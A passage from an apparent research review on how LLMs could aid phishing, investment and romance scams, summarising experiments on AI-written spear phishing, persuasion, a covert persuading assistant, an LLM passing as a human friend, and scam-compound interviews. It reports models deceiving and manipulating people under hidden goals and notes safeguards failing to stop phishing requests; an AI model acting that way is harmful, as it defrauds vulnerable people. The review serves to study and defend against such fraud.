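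One of the people who clicked was Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, who followed a link about a senior discount program. "I don't really need a discount," he told Reuters. He had earlier given his credit card details to a real scammer who claimed Gan owed delivery fees, but his bank blocked the $200 charge. Counting everyone who clicked as a victim would include him both times, although he lost no money.

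The safeguards built into the models did not reliably stop requests for emails like these.

### AI and human writers

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written phishing emails with emails written by human experts. The experiment, which also underlies the break-even estimates for automated phishing, randomly assigned 101 people recruited around universities to four groups. In the group sent a generic email adapted from real spam, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for an email written by human experts, and also 54% when an AI tool researched each person and wrote them a separate email. When people checked and edited the AI's work, 56% clicked.

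With about 25 people in each group, the tie between AI and human experts is very imprecise. The true rate for either could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%, and AI might be up to 25 percentage points better or worse than the experts.

The experiment also compared one shared email with some two dozen individual ones. The experts wrote a single message about a research project broad enough to suit anyone in the group, while the AI tailored its message to each recipient. The shared email did surprisingly well, perhaps because the recipients had so much in common. One message can also fit a congregation, so a fraudster may gain little by researching each member.

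A formatting mistake may have raised the experts' 54% click rate. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link accidentally covered a long block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). Heiding and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary inboxes. The participants had signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, and they had supplied their affiliation and field of work, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. About 40% of those who received AI emails said the personal details made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% of the experts' group and nobody in the generic group.

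Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which gives a better idea of what happens in a working inbox. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), they sent emails to 7,741 staff addresses at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, as part of the university's regular phishing training. The table uses their counts.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
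| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues report a rate of 10.0% for AI-personalized emails, calculated as a share of emails sent. Their other three rates are shares of emails delivered, and on that basis the rate for AI-personalized emails is 10.4%.

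The two generic emails did about equally well, but one was a survey invitation and the other a password notice, so authorship wasn't the only difference between them. Still, the result agrees with an earlier study by Bethany and colleagues, summarized by Czybik and colleagues, which tested phishing emails in an organization with 9,129 recipients and found that AI-written ones could match those written by people. For mass emails, then, AI mainly saves the fraudster time.

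AI seems to be catching up with skilled human writers. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's group, according to Czybik and colleagues, up to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by the AI model GPT-4 and up to 79% on emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. In the 2026 paper, the rates were level. The two experiments were small and used different emails, so they are weak evidence of a trend at best. But the 2026 paper used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and fraudsters can now use much better ones.

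### What personalization adds

At Braunschweig, software searched the web for each email address, summarized what it found about the person and wrote an email from a plausible academic sender. A senior researcher with phishing expertise did the same by hand for 100 randomly chosen people, spending seven minutes on each. The researcher used the same number of web pages per person and the same invented senders as the software.

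Recipients clicked on the human-written emails more than twice as often as on the AI ones. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because even the low end of the margin of error for the human-written emails (about 17%) is well above 10.4%, but it may depend on the skill of one writer. The AI emails also came from fairly small models run on the researchers' own hardware, and ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients in an informal trial. Everyone had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all four click rates. The university's spam filter let every message through by arrangement.

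Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate, but that estimate looks too high because most of the generic emails went to people without public information, who clicked less. Only 4,010 of the addresses had any public information attached, and emails to the rest could not be personalized. Among people who received a generic email, 3.6% of those without public information clicked, compared with 5.9% of those with it. Some of the addresses without public information may have belonged to people who hardly used them.

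Among people with public information, AI personalization raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a ratio of about 1.8. The paper also gives a ratio of 2.74, but this matches the published counts only if the emails that the human expert personalized are included. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4. Even a ratio of 1.8 is large for something that costs three cents. The difference is statistically clear when compared with both generic emails together, but borderline when compared with only the AI-written one.

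The increase also depended heavily on how much the software could find out about a person. The researchers split the people with public information into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile the software wrote.

| Public information | Clicked, AI-personalized | Clicked, generic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
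| High | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

### Why more information can backfire

People with the richest public profiles were half as likely as everyone else to click on a personalized email, and personalization barely raised their click rate. They don't seem to be warier in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as others did, though the numbers are small.

Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop in clicks to how the model handled long inputs. When it had only a few facts about someone, it repeated them in a short, concrete email, but when it had many, it paraphrased and drifted toward general themes, leaving fewer details the recipient would recognize. The measurements support this only weakly. In the high-information group, 70% of emails had almost no overlap with the most frequent words in the person's profile, compared with 62% in the medium group and 65%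 in the low group. Differences that small probably don't explain why the click rate halved.

Another explanation is that the people with the longest profiles were established academics. Most of the personalized emails were conference invitations, offers to collaborate and similar messages, which well-known professors receive constantly and have learned to ignore. The generic emails were about a password and a survey, so clicks on them wouldn't show this habit. The researchers collected clicks anonymously and without demographic information, so they can't test this explanation.

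Either explanation suggests that a person doesn't need a large online presence to be a good target. A retired widow who appears online only in her husband's obituary and a church newsletter resembles the low-information group more than the professors. If the result applies to her, a few correct facts may be enough to make a phishing email work.

The personal details in a phishing email have to be correct. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers about their jobs and had an LLM use those details to write eight phishing emails for each person. The emails used four levels of detail, and participants rated how convincing each one was and chose what they would do with it.

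| Details the model received | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds that a participant would open the link rose by 28% with each added level of detail in the email. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this increase would raise a 32% chance of opening the link to about 37%. Only the most detailed emails differed clearly from the least detailed ones.

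These answers are a poor guide to how often people would really click. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, yet in more than a third of their answers they said they would open the link. The survey is more useful for comparing the levels and for the reasons people gave.

About a third of the comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail didn't fit. One participant rejected an email that mentioned lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans." Another worked somewhere that had no events coordination team. The participants had supplied accurate facts, but the model added plausible details of its own. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because a real request would have come by phone or workplace chat.

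An outsider who writes to a congregation faces both problems. The church website may give the pastor's name and the date of the fundraiser, but it won't show that the treasurer always asks for money in person. If a model's guess about such customs is wrong, the message could expose the fraudster.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that weak personalization makes AI-written emails more suspicious. Participants rated 35 such emails, and seven of the ten they found most suspicious were weakly personalized, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Many of the suspicious emails were also types of scam that usually come from strangers, such as scare messages, so weak personalization may not be the only reason.

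Phishing emails may sometimes work better when tailored to a group than to an individual. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, describes a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails that AI tailored to the organization led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that very personal messages may arouse suspicion. If this holds outside offices, it matters for affinity fraud, where the pitch already relies most on shared faith or language.

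Francia and colleagues also found that people who would not open the link became less likely to report the email as the emails became more detailed. The share who would report it fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Deleting a message protects only the recipient. In a close-knit group, where one warning can reach nearly everyone, the fraudster could find it easier to deceive other members if more people delete the email instead of reporting it.

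Age made no reliable difference in the survey, but the participants' average age was 37 and none was over 69.

### Clicks and costs per 1,000 emails

As a rough comparison, at the Braunschweig click rates per email sent, a fraudster sending 1,000 personalized emails would get about 100 clicks with AI and about 240 with a human expert.

AI personalization costs about three cents per email, mostly for renting a graphics processor, so 1,000 emails cost about $30. One machine can generate them in about 12.5 hours with no human time. The expert needs seven minutes per email, or 117 hours for all 1,000. Heiding and colleagues use two hourly wages in their estimates, $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 as a global average, and the table uses both.

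| Personalized by | Clicks | Working hours | Cost | Cost per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 100 | 0 | $30 | $0.30 |
| A person paid $2.25 an hour | 240 | 117 | $263 | $1.09 |
| A person paid $34.55 an hour | 240 | 117 | $4,031 | $16.80 |

Researching each target by hand could take many more hours. Heiding and colleagues did this for four people and wrote an email for each, which took about 34 minutes per person, or 560 hours per 1,000 emails. They never sent those emails to participants, so we don't know whether the extra time would have produced more clicks. Their AI emails cost about four cents each.

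AI is the better choice for a fraudster with an unlimited supply of addresses. The $263 that pays the cheaper human writer would buy about 8,750 AI emails, which would get about 875 clicks. Skill matters more when the list is short. If the targets are the 1,000 Korean-speaking retirees in one city, the fraudster can't find more, and a human writer's 140 extra clicks may be worth the extra cost. Each extra click costs $1.66 at the lower wage and $28.58 at the higher one.

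Whether a fraudster should hire a human writer depends on what a click is worth. At the middle conversion rate in Heiding and colleagues' break-even estimates (2.35%) and their $136 payment, a click is worth about $3.20, which would justify hiring the writer at the lower wage but not at the higher one. If each payer lost $2,000 instead, a click would be worth $47, and hiring the writer would pay at either wage. Small groups with savings may therefore be the last targets for which fraudsters replace skilled people with software. But if newer models can match the expert's 24%, the fraudster has no reason to pay for an expert.

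The weakest part of the calculation is the share of people who pay after clicking, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of it. At the lowest and highest rates they used, 0.6% and 7.9%, the AI's 100 clicks would produce about 0.6 to 8 payers, and the expert's 240 clicks about 1.4 to 19. This uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the AI and the expert.

The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to pay whichever email they click on. But by Herley's argument, a more believable message should attract more people who later back out. The Utrecht thesis found that the most personal tailoring doesn't necessarily lead to the most completed actions.

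### The missing experiment

None of the four studies varied age, AI authorship and personalization together.

| Study | Age | AI compared with human writing | Personalization varied | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heiding and Lermen | Seniors only | No | No | Clicks |
| Heiding and colleagues | No comparison | Yes, but the human email was shared | Yes, but mixed with authorship | Clicks |
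| Czybik and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Clicks |
| Francia and colleagues | 19 to 69, no clear effect | No | Yes, four levels | Stated intention |

The Braunschweig experiment comes closest, and its 7,741 addresses are more than enough for a better design. Researchers could send younger and older people four kinds of email, generic or personalized and written by AI or a person. Detecting a rise in clicks from 5% to 10% between any two of the eight groups would take about 430 people per group, or roughly 3,400 in all. Testing whether personalization works better on older people than on younger ones would take several times as many.

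Recruiting retired people would be the hard part. A university can send test emails to its whole staff, but retired people have no employer to run the exercise, so researchers would have to rely on volunteers again. There is also no evidence here on how well AI-written emails work in Haitian Creole or Korean, because Heiding and Lermen tested only English and the other three studies took place at universities or among employed Americans.

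None of the four studies measured money lost. Researchers could come closer to measuring losses by recording who types card details into a harmless page or agrees to a payment that never goes through.

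## Experiments on personalized argument and sustained conversation

A phishing scammer only needs the victim to click, but someone selling a fake investment has to convince the victim that it is sound, and in romance baiting this comes after weeks of conversation. Researchers have tested how well LLMs can persuade people and sustain a conversation. Most of the tests were about politics, a few involved small sums of money, and one followed people through seven days of chat.

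### Tailoring an argument to one person

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults and used 19 LLMs to try to change their minds on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

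The researchers personalized the arguments in three ways. The simplest was to give the model the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for holding it. They also trained models on conversations labeled with the participants' opinions and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party. And they built software that used the same information to pick the most promising of several possible replies. On average, personalized conversations moved people 0.43 percentage points further than otherwise similar conversations (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

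Other changes mattered more.

| Change | Extra movement (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Personalizing the argument | 0.43 |
| Using a model trained with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, not just to persuade | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with software that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
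| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, but a fraudster would not need the claims to be accurate. If the result carries over from politics to investments, a fraudster would gain more from having a model invent many figures than from giving it information about the victim.

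Fraudsters wouldn't need a leading company's model to do this. The reply-picking software raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the software took more than 56,000 conversations, each with a record of how far the person's opinion moved. Most fraudsters lack such data, but a scam operation that keeps its chat logs knows which conversations ended in payment.

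Personalization may have added so little because people who argue about a policy for nine minutes explain what they think, and any LLM can respond to that without a profile. A profile compiled in advance is probably more useful in a first email, when the sender has nothing else to go on.

Some smaller studies have found bigger effects. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported experiments with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT matched ads and political appeals to psychological traits, such as personality or moral values. The matched messages were more persuasive than unmatched ones. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues published an experiment in which people debated a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the person they were debating, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 and human debaters differed in persuasiveness,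 GPT-4 with those facts did better 64% of the time. Without the facts, it did not clearly differ from the human debaters.

Salvi's result is weaker evidence for personalization than it first appears. The AI clearly led humans when it had personal facts, and its lead was unclear when it didn't, but this doesn't establish that the facts made the difference. Each comparison also involved only about 300 people, far too few to measure an effect as small as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

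Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that the results conflict partly because researchers mean different things by personalization. Matz's messages were short and matched to a trait, while Hackenburg's models could use the person's own opinions and a whole conversation. A short ad has room for one appeal, so choosing the right one may matter more than in a conversation.

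Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Only one of the 12 comparisons used personalization, and it came from Salvi's experiment, so the pooled result provides almost no evidence about whether personalization works. Five of the 12 also used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. But even an LLM that was only as persuasive as a human would be useful to a scammer, given that Squire's simulated scam conversations cost about 1.5 cents each.

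### Appeals for money

Giving money away is a harder test of persuasion than agreeing with a statement. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave US participants a ten-cent bonus and showed them six social media posts asking for donations to cancer research charities. Some posts were generic, some matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some matched a very different person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might see a post meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman. GPT-4.5 and human writers both produced posts of each kind.

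In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts drew average donations of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones.

Readers' opinions of the posts were more consistent. In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 against 4.94 out of 7 in the second). Human-written posts had no clear penalty for wrong tailoring, perhaps because their writers followed the description of the audience less closely. GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than human ones in both experiments (14.2% of the bonus against 12.7% in the first, and 13.3% against 10.5% in the second).

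Participants who were more religious tended to give more, with a correlation of about 0.2. A congregation may therefore be receptive to a fake charity even if the appeal isn't tailored to it. But only ten cents was at stake, so the donations are weak evidence of what people would do with their savings.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The researchers in the experiments above made sure that everyone saw a persuasive message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary use of an AI assistant. They built the assistant, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the test began. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could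 raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other participants used an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

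Part of the reason is that the assistant rarely made the covert arguments. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation on the subject, compared with 212 in the open group. But participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded than others, so more frequent mentions may not have helped. Participants in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

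Many participants had also imported their preferences from an assistant they already used, and they had a month to get used to the new one. Even with this familiarity and personal information, the covert arguments were not effective.

Unlike a company that secretly steers its chatbot, a scammer chooses the subject, so the open conversation is the closer comparison once a victim is discussing an investment. But most people who receive a scam text never reply. To estimate the effect across all recipients, the 21-point effect among paid participants would have to be multiplied by the share who reply. Low engagement also limited the covert assistant's effect.

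### Chatbots that give investment advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could change people's decisions about public policy, health and finance. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, including 3,309 for the finance test. Participants in that test divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the United States) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one fund, or read cards with arguments for the same fund. In some chats, the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as fear, guilt and false urgency.

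| Outcome in the finance test | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched their main investment to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Put much more into the promoted fund they already preferred | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Staked a small real bonus on their final choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

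The model's advantage over the cards was nearly 30 points when people switched hypothetical money, but only 8 to 10 points when they decided whether to risk a real bonus of about a dollar. These outcomes measure different things, since someone could follow the model's advice and still prefer to keep the dollar. Even so, the drop is a reason not to use changes in hypothetical investments to predict payments to scammers.

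Telling the AI to manipulate people made little difference to the results. It made them somewhat more likely to add to a fund they already preferred, but the differences in switching funds and staking the bonus were small enough to be chance. In the policy conversations, the only ones the researchers searched for manipulative tactics, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. Real scammers often tell victims to act at once, which also stops them from phoning a relative. The experiment couldn't measure that effect because participants were already deciding alone at a computer.

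The model was most effective in finance. In the policy test, it roughly doubled the odds that people would switch sides, compared with the cards. In the health test, a model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. The researchers note that the health cards were unusually persuasive and that the model's built-in caution on medical topics may have made it less engaging. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on English-speaking Americans may be a poor guide to how people in an immigrant community would respond.

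A University of Bayreuth study included human persuaders, unlike the DeepMind experiment. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. The funds charged different fees, so one always paid out more for the same investment. Participants could discuss the choice with an adviser, whom the researchers had randomly assigned to promote either the better or the worse fund. The adviser was a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, another participant, or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. Human advisers earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they were promoting.

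Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other participants | 49% | 80% |
| Self-described professionals | 38% | 82% |
| Chatbot | 35% | 89% |

A chatbot with no stated affiliation reduced correct choices by 29.3 percentage points when it promoted the worse fund, about twice the reduction caused by lay advisers. Its effect differed from that of professionals by less than 4 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

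Some participants learned that their bank had provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice. They still followed its advice about as often as everyone else. The chatbot also swayed people who had invested larger amounts, who tended to be more financially literate. Among them, 88% chose the better fund on their own, but only 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the other one.

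Under the experiment's rules, a participant who invested the maximum in the wrong fund would lose about 2% of its value, or roughly six pence on average. People who defer to an adviser over six pence may still check carefully before sending $22,000. Participants had also already agreed to invest, and both funds paid out, whereas a scammer has to persuade the victim to invest and to trust whoever holds the money.

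### Counterarguments and older adults

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, compared 74 people aged 65 to 83 with 56 students aged 19 to 28 in Japan. Participants considered two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. The sacrifice means pulling a switch to divert the trolley in one version and pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. After answering, participants watched a video of ChatGPT generating arguments against their answer, read the arguments aloud, and answered again.

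Older participants reversed their answers more often than younger ones, 39% versus 23% in the switch version and 41% versus 32% in the footbridge version. The difference between the age groups fell just short of statistical significance, as chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. In the switch version, older participants did move clearly further along the answer scale.

Older people who changed their minds in the footbridge version scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't, but there was no clear difference in the switch version. Participants of any age were more likely to reverse an answer they had found difficult. In the switch version, they were also more likely to reverse one they had less confidence in. Their general trust in AI made no detectable difference. These results suggest that an unfamiliar and confusing choice, such as whether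 to buy cryptocurrency, may leave someone more open to an LLM's arguments than a favorable view of AI would.

The experiment can't show that LLMs are especially persuasive to older people, because no human presented the same arguments. Only 12% of the older participants had used an LLM, compared with 84% of the students, so novelty may explain some of the gap. The experimenter also reminded each participant of their first answer and then had them read out the case against it, which could make anyone feel they ought to reconsider. Changing one's mind about a trolley problem also isn't a mistake, since these problems have no correct answer. However, the older participants had above-average IQ scores, so the results may understate the effect on older people in general.

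### Seven days of chat

Romance baiting depends on more than one conversation. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer messaged two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The researchers said both partners were people, but one was an LLM agent.

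The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4o for summaries and backup. To make it seem human, the researchers added software that split long replies into several texts, inserted small typos and waited up to a few minutes before answering. The agent kept daily summaries of the conversation, went offline at night and started new conversations after long silences. Both partners had similar made-up life stories and a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, but the conversations stayed platonic.

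On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, much as a scammer would recommend a fake investment platform. The LLM persuaded 46% of volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also sent most of their messages to the LLM, and one described its company as "almost addictive." They reported trusting it more than the human partners.

Only 22 people completed the study and entered the analysis, so the percentages represent about ten people who installed the LLM's app and four who installed the human's. Because each volunteer had both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed one app but not the other, which can't be worked out from the percentages. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it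 would do so about 18% of the time. The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger, since chance would produce that difference less than 1% of the time.

The two requests also differed, since the human partners recommended a puzzle app and the LLM a productivity app, each with its own pretext. The volunteers came from a university community and may have found the productivity app more useful. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. A chatbot that outperforms staff who are fitting the conversations into a working day could still do worse than an experienced scammer.

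The volunteers also differed from scam victims. They had agreed to chat with strangers every day, and ten of the 32 who enrolled dropped out, so those who remained may have enjoyed the conversations more than most people would. For ethical reasons, the researchers screened out people in severe distress, some of whom would be particularly attractive targets. Some volunteers were 65 or older, but a sample of 22 is too small to produce a separate result for them. Installing a free app also costs nothing, unlike sending money to a scammer.

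Even so, the trial is evidence that an LLM can pass as a human friend for a week, which experiments with a single message or a nine-minute debate can't show. The same researchers interviewed scam workers, who said that senior staff take over once the victim is ready to invest. If so, a scam operation could use an LLM for the weeks of friendly conversation and still have people handle the money.

### True details and false identities

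Personalization seems to have a much larger effect in phishing experiments than in political ones. In the phishing experiment at Braunschweig, it raised the click rate by about three-quarters among people about whom public information was available. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it made conversations only about 5% more persuasive.

The most likely explanation is that personal details serve different purposes in phishing and in argument, though this is an inference from comparing the studies, none of which tested it. Someone who receives a phishing email has to decide whether the sender is genuine, and a true personal detail is evidence that they are. A person weighing an argument is deciding whether it is right, which doesn't depend on what the speaker knows about them. For example, a fund with lower fees is no better an investment if the person recommending it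 knows which church the buyer attends.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference clearer:

odds that the sender is genuine = odds before seeing the detail × (share of genuine senders who would include it ÷ share of impostors who would).

Suppose a churchgoer thinks there is a one in five chance that an email really comes from the pastor, or odds of 1 to 4. The email mentions Saturday's fundraiser. If 60% of the pastor's real emails would mention it but only 3% of fake ones would, the detail multiplies the odds by 20, to 5 to 1, and the churchgoer should now be about 83% sure the email is real. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a small fact can be so convincing.

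If LLMs make the research so easy that 60% of impostors can mention the fundraiser too, the detail multiplies the odds by one, so the churchgoer should be no more confident than before. People who learned to trust such details when only insiders knew them will probably keep doing so for a while, and that is when the details will be most useful to fraudsters.

This explanation fits several of the results. In the political and investment experiments, participants who talked to a chatbot generally had no claimed identity to check, so personal details could only improve the argument. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, people rejected emails that got a detail about their job wrong, as we would expect if they were using such details to check the sender.

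But there are other explanations. A personalized email may be more interesting, since an invitation to a conference in the reader's own field is worth opening whoever sent it. Clicking also commits the reader to nothing, whereas changing a political opinion may mean giving up a view held for years. And in a long conversation, as noted above, a model without a profile can learn much of what it needs from what the person says.

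To test how personal details make a message more persuasive, an experiment could send the same investment offer in four versions. The sender would either claim to belong to the recipient's church or admit to being a stranger, and the message would either include a true detail about the congregation or not. If details work by supporting a false identity, they should make the offer much more persuasive from the supposed member but hardly more persuasive from the stranger. If they work by making the message more interesting, they should make it more persuasive from both.

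The experiment should measure the share of people who start a payment that never goes through. If the detail raised that share from 6% to 10% for the supposed member and left it at 6% for the stranger, the experiment would need about 1,270 people per version, or roughly 5,100 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would need the consent of the congregations involved, and members who agreed to take part would probably be more suspicious than usual.

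Whether personal details work by supporting a false identity matters most for affinity fraud. If they do, the political experiments understate how much personalization could help an outsider who pretends to belong to the community. The experiments may be a better guide to romance baiting, where the scammer usually invents someone the victim has never met and so has no existing relationship to imitate.

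## Interviews and threat reports from inside scam operations

In the trial by Gressel and colleagues, an LLM kept up a convincing friendship for a week, but a trial can't show whether scammers use LLMs this way. The same researchers interviewed people who had worked in Southeast Asia's scam compounds, guarded sites where gangs house and often confine their workers. AI companies have reported on scammers who used their models, and police and UN agencies have assessed the scam industry as a whole.

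### How a compound divides the work

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking, and 30 had other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers use these accounts to describe a romance-baiting scam in three stages.

Workers first make contact by sending "wrong number" texts or writing from fake dating profiles. One survivor said that in the first few conversations they had to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue.

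Building trust takes weeks or months. Workers follow scripts to message the target every day, usually posing as someone attractive and wealthy. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask about the details of that business.

Once the target trusts this invented person, workers hand the conversation to senior staff. The senior staff bring the target onto a fake trading platform, often let them withdraw some early "profits," and then press for larger sums. One worker had heard that a copy of such a platform cost a little over $200.

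The researchers mapped the staff of one division in Myanmar, which had about 300 people, and found that 87% of them, or about 260, worked on contact and trust-building. Their main job was sending messages, so the researchers think LLMs could replace much of the workforce. Other gangs may divide the work differently.

Workers screen targets for money, which they infer from a person's job, lifestyle and assets, and for signs of susceptibility, such as loneliness, eagerness to reply and a lack of skepticism. They drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts, as Herley's argument predicts when each target takes weeks of labor. Age isn't among the criteria the researchers list, but a lonely retired person with savings meets both, so a gang could end up with many older victims without looking for older people.

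### What workers use AI for

The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said workers used ChatGPT every day, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, a service that hides the user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

Workers routinely used ChatGPT to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as "upper-class professional," to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish and Portuguese, and to write replies to targets' messages. They also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. In this study, "routine" means that at least 75% of the insiders described the practice. Fewer than 35% described experiments with automation, such as generating many versions of an opening text or having one worker answer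 several targets at once with an LLM's help.

Nobody reported a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message a model reads and writes. Squire's simulated scam conversations cost 1.5 cents each, but a romance-baiting conversation is far longer, and the model must reread its instructions and the recent messages every time it replies. If it replies to one target 100 times a day and reads 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) each time, reading them costs $1.20 a day at $3 per million tokens, compared with about 33 cents a day per chat for the trafficked worker in the earlier example.

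These inputs are assumptions, but they show how the insiders could have been right. The answer could change quickly, since at a tenth of that price the software would cost 12 cents a day, less than the worker.

Gangs have other reasons to keep using human workers. Compounds charge workers inflated prices for amenities and hold them in debt, neither of which is possible with software. Insiders also said that managers trust only their most skilled staff with the extraction stage, because one mistake can waste weeks of work.

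Payment data suggest that people were still doing some of the work in romance-baiting scams. Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that since about 2022, payments to these scams have dropped notably during the week of Chinese New Year (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Burns Koven offered the drop as evidence that the gangs have strong ties to East and Southeast Asia. It also suggests that the scams depend partly on people, since software can keep running through a holiday. Those people could be extracting money from victims or laundering it, however, rather than handling the daily chat.

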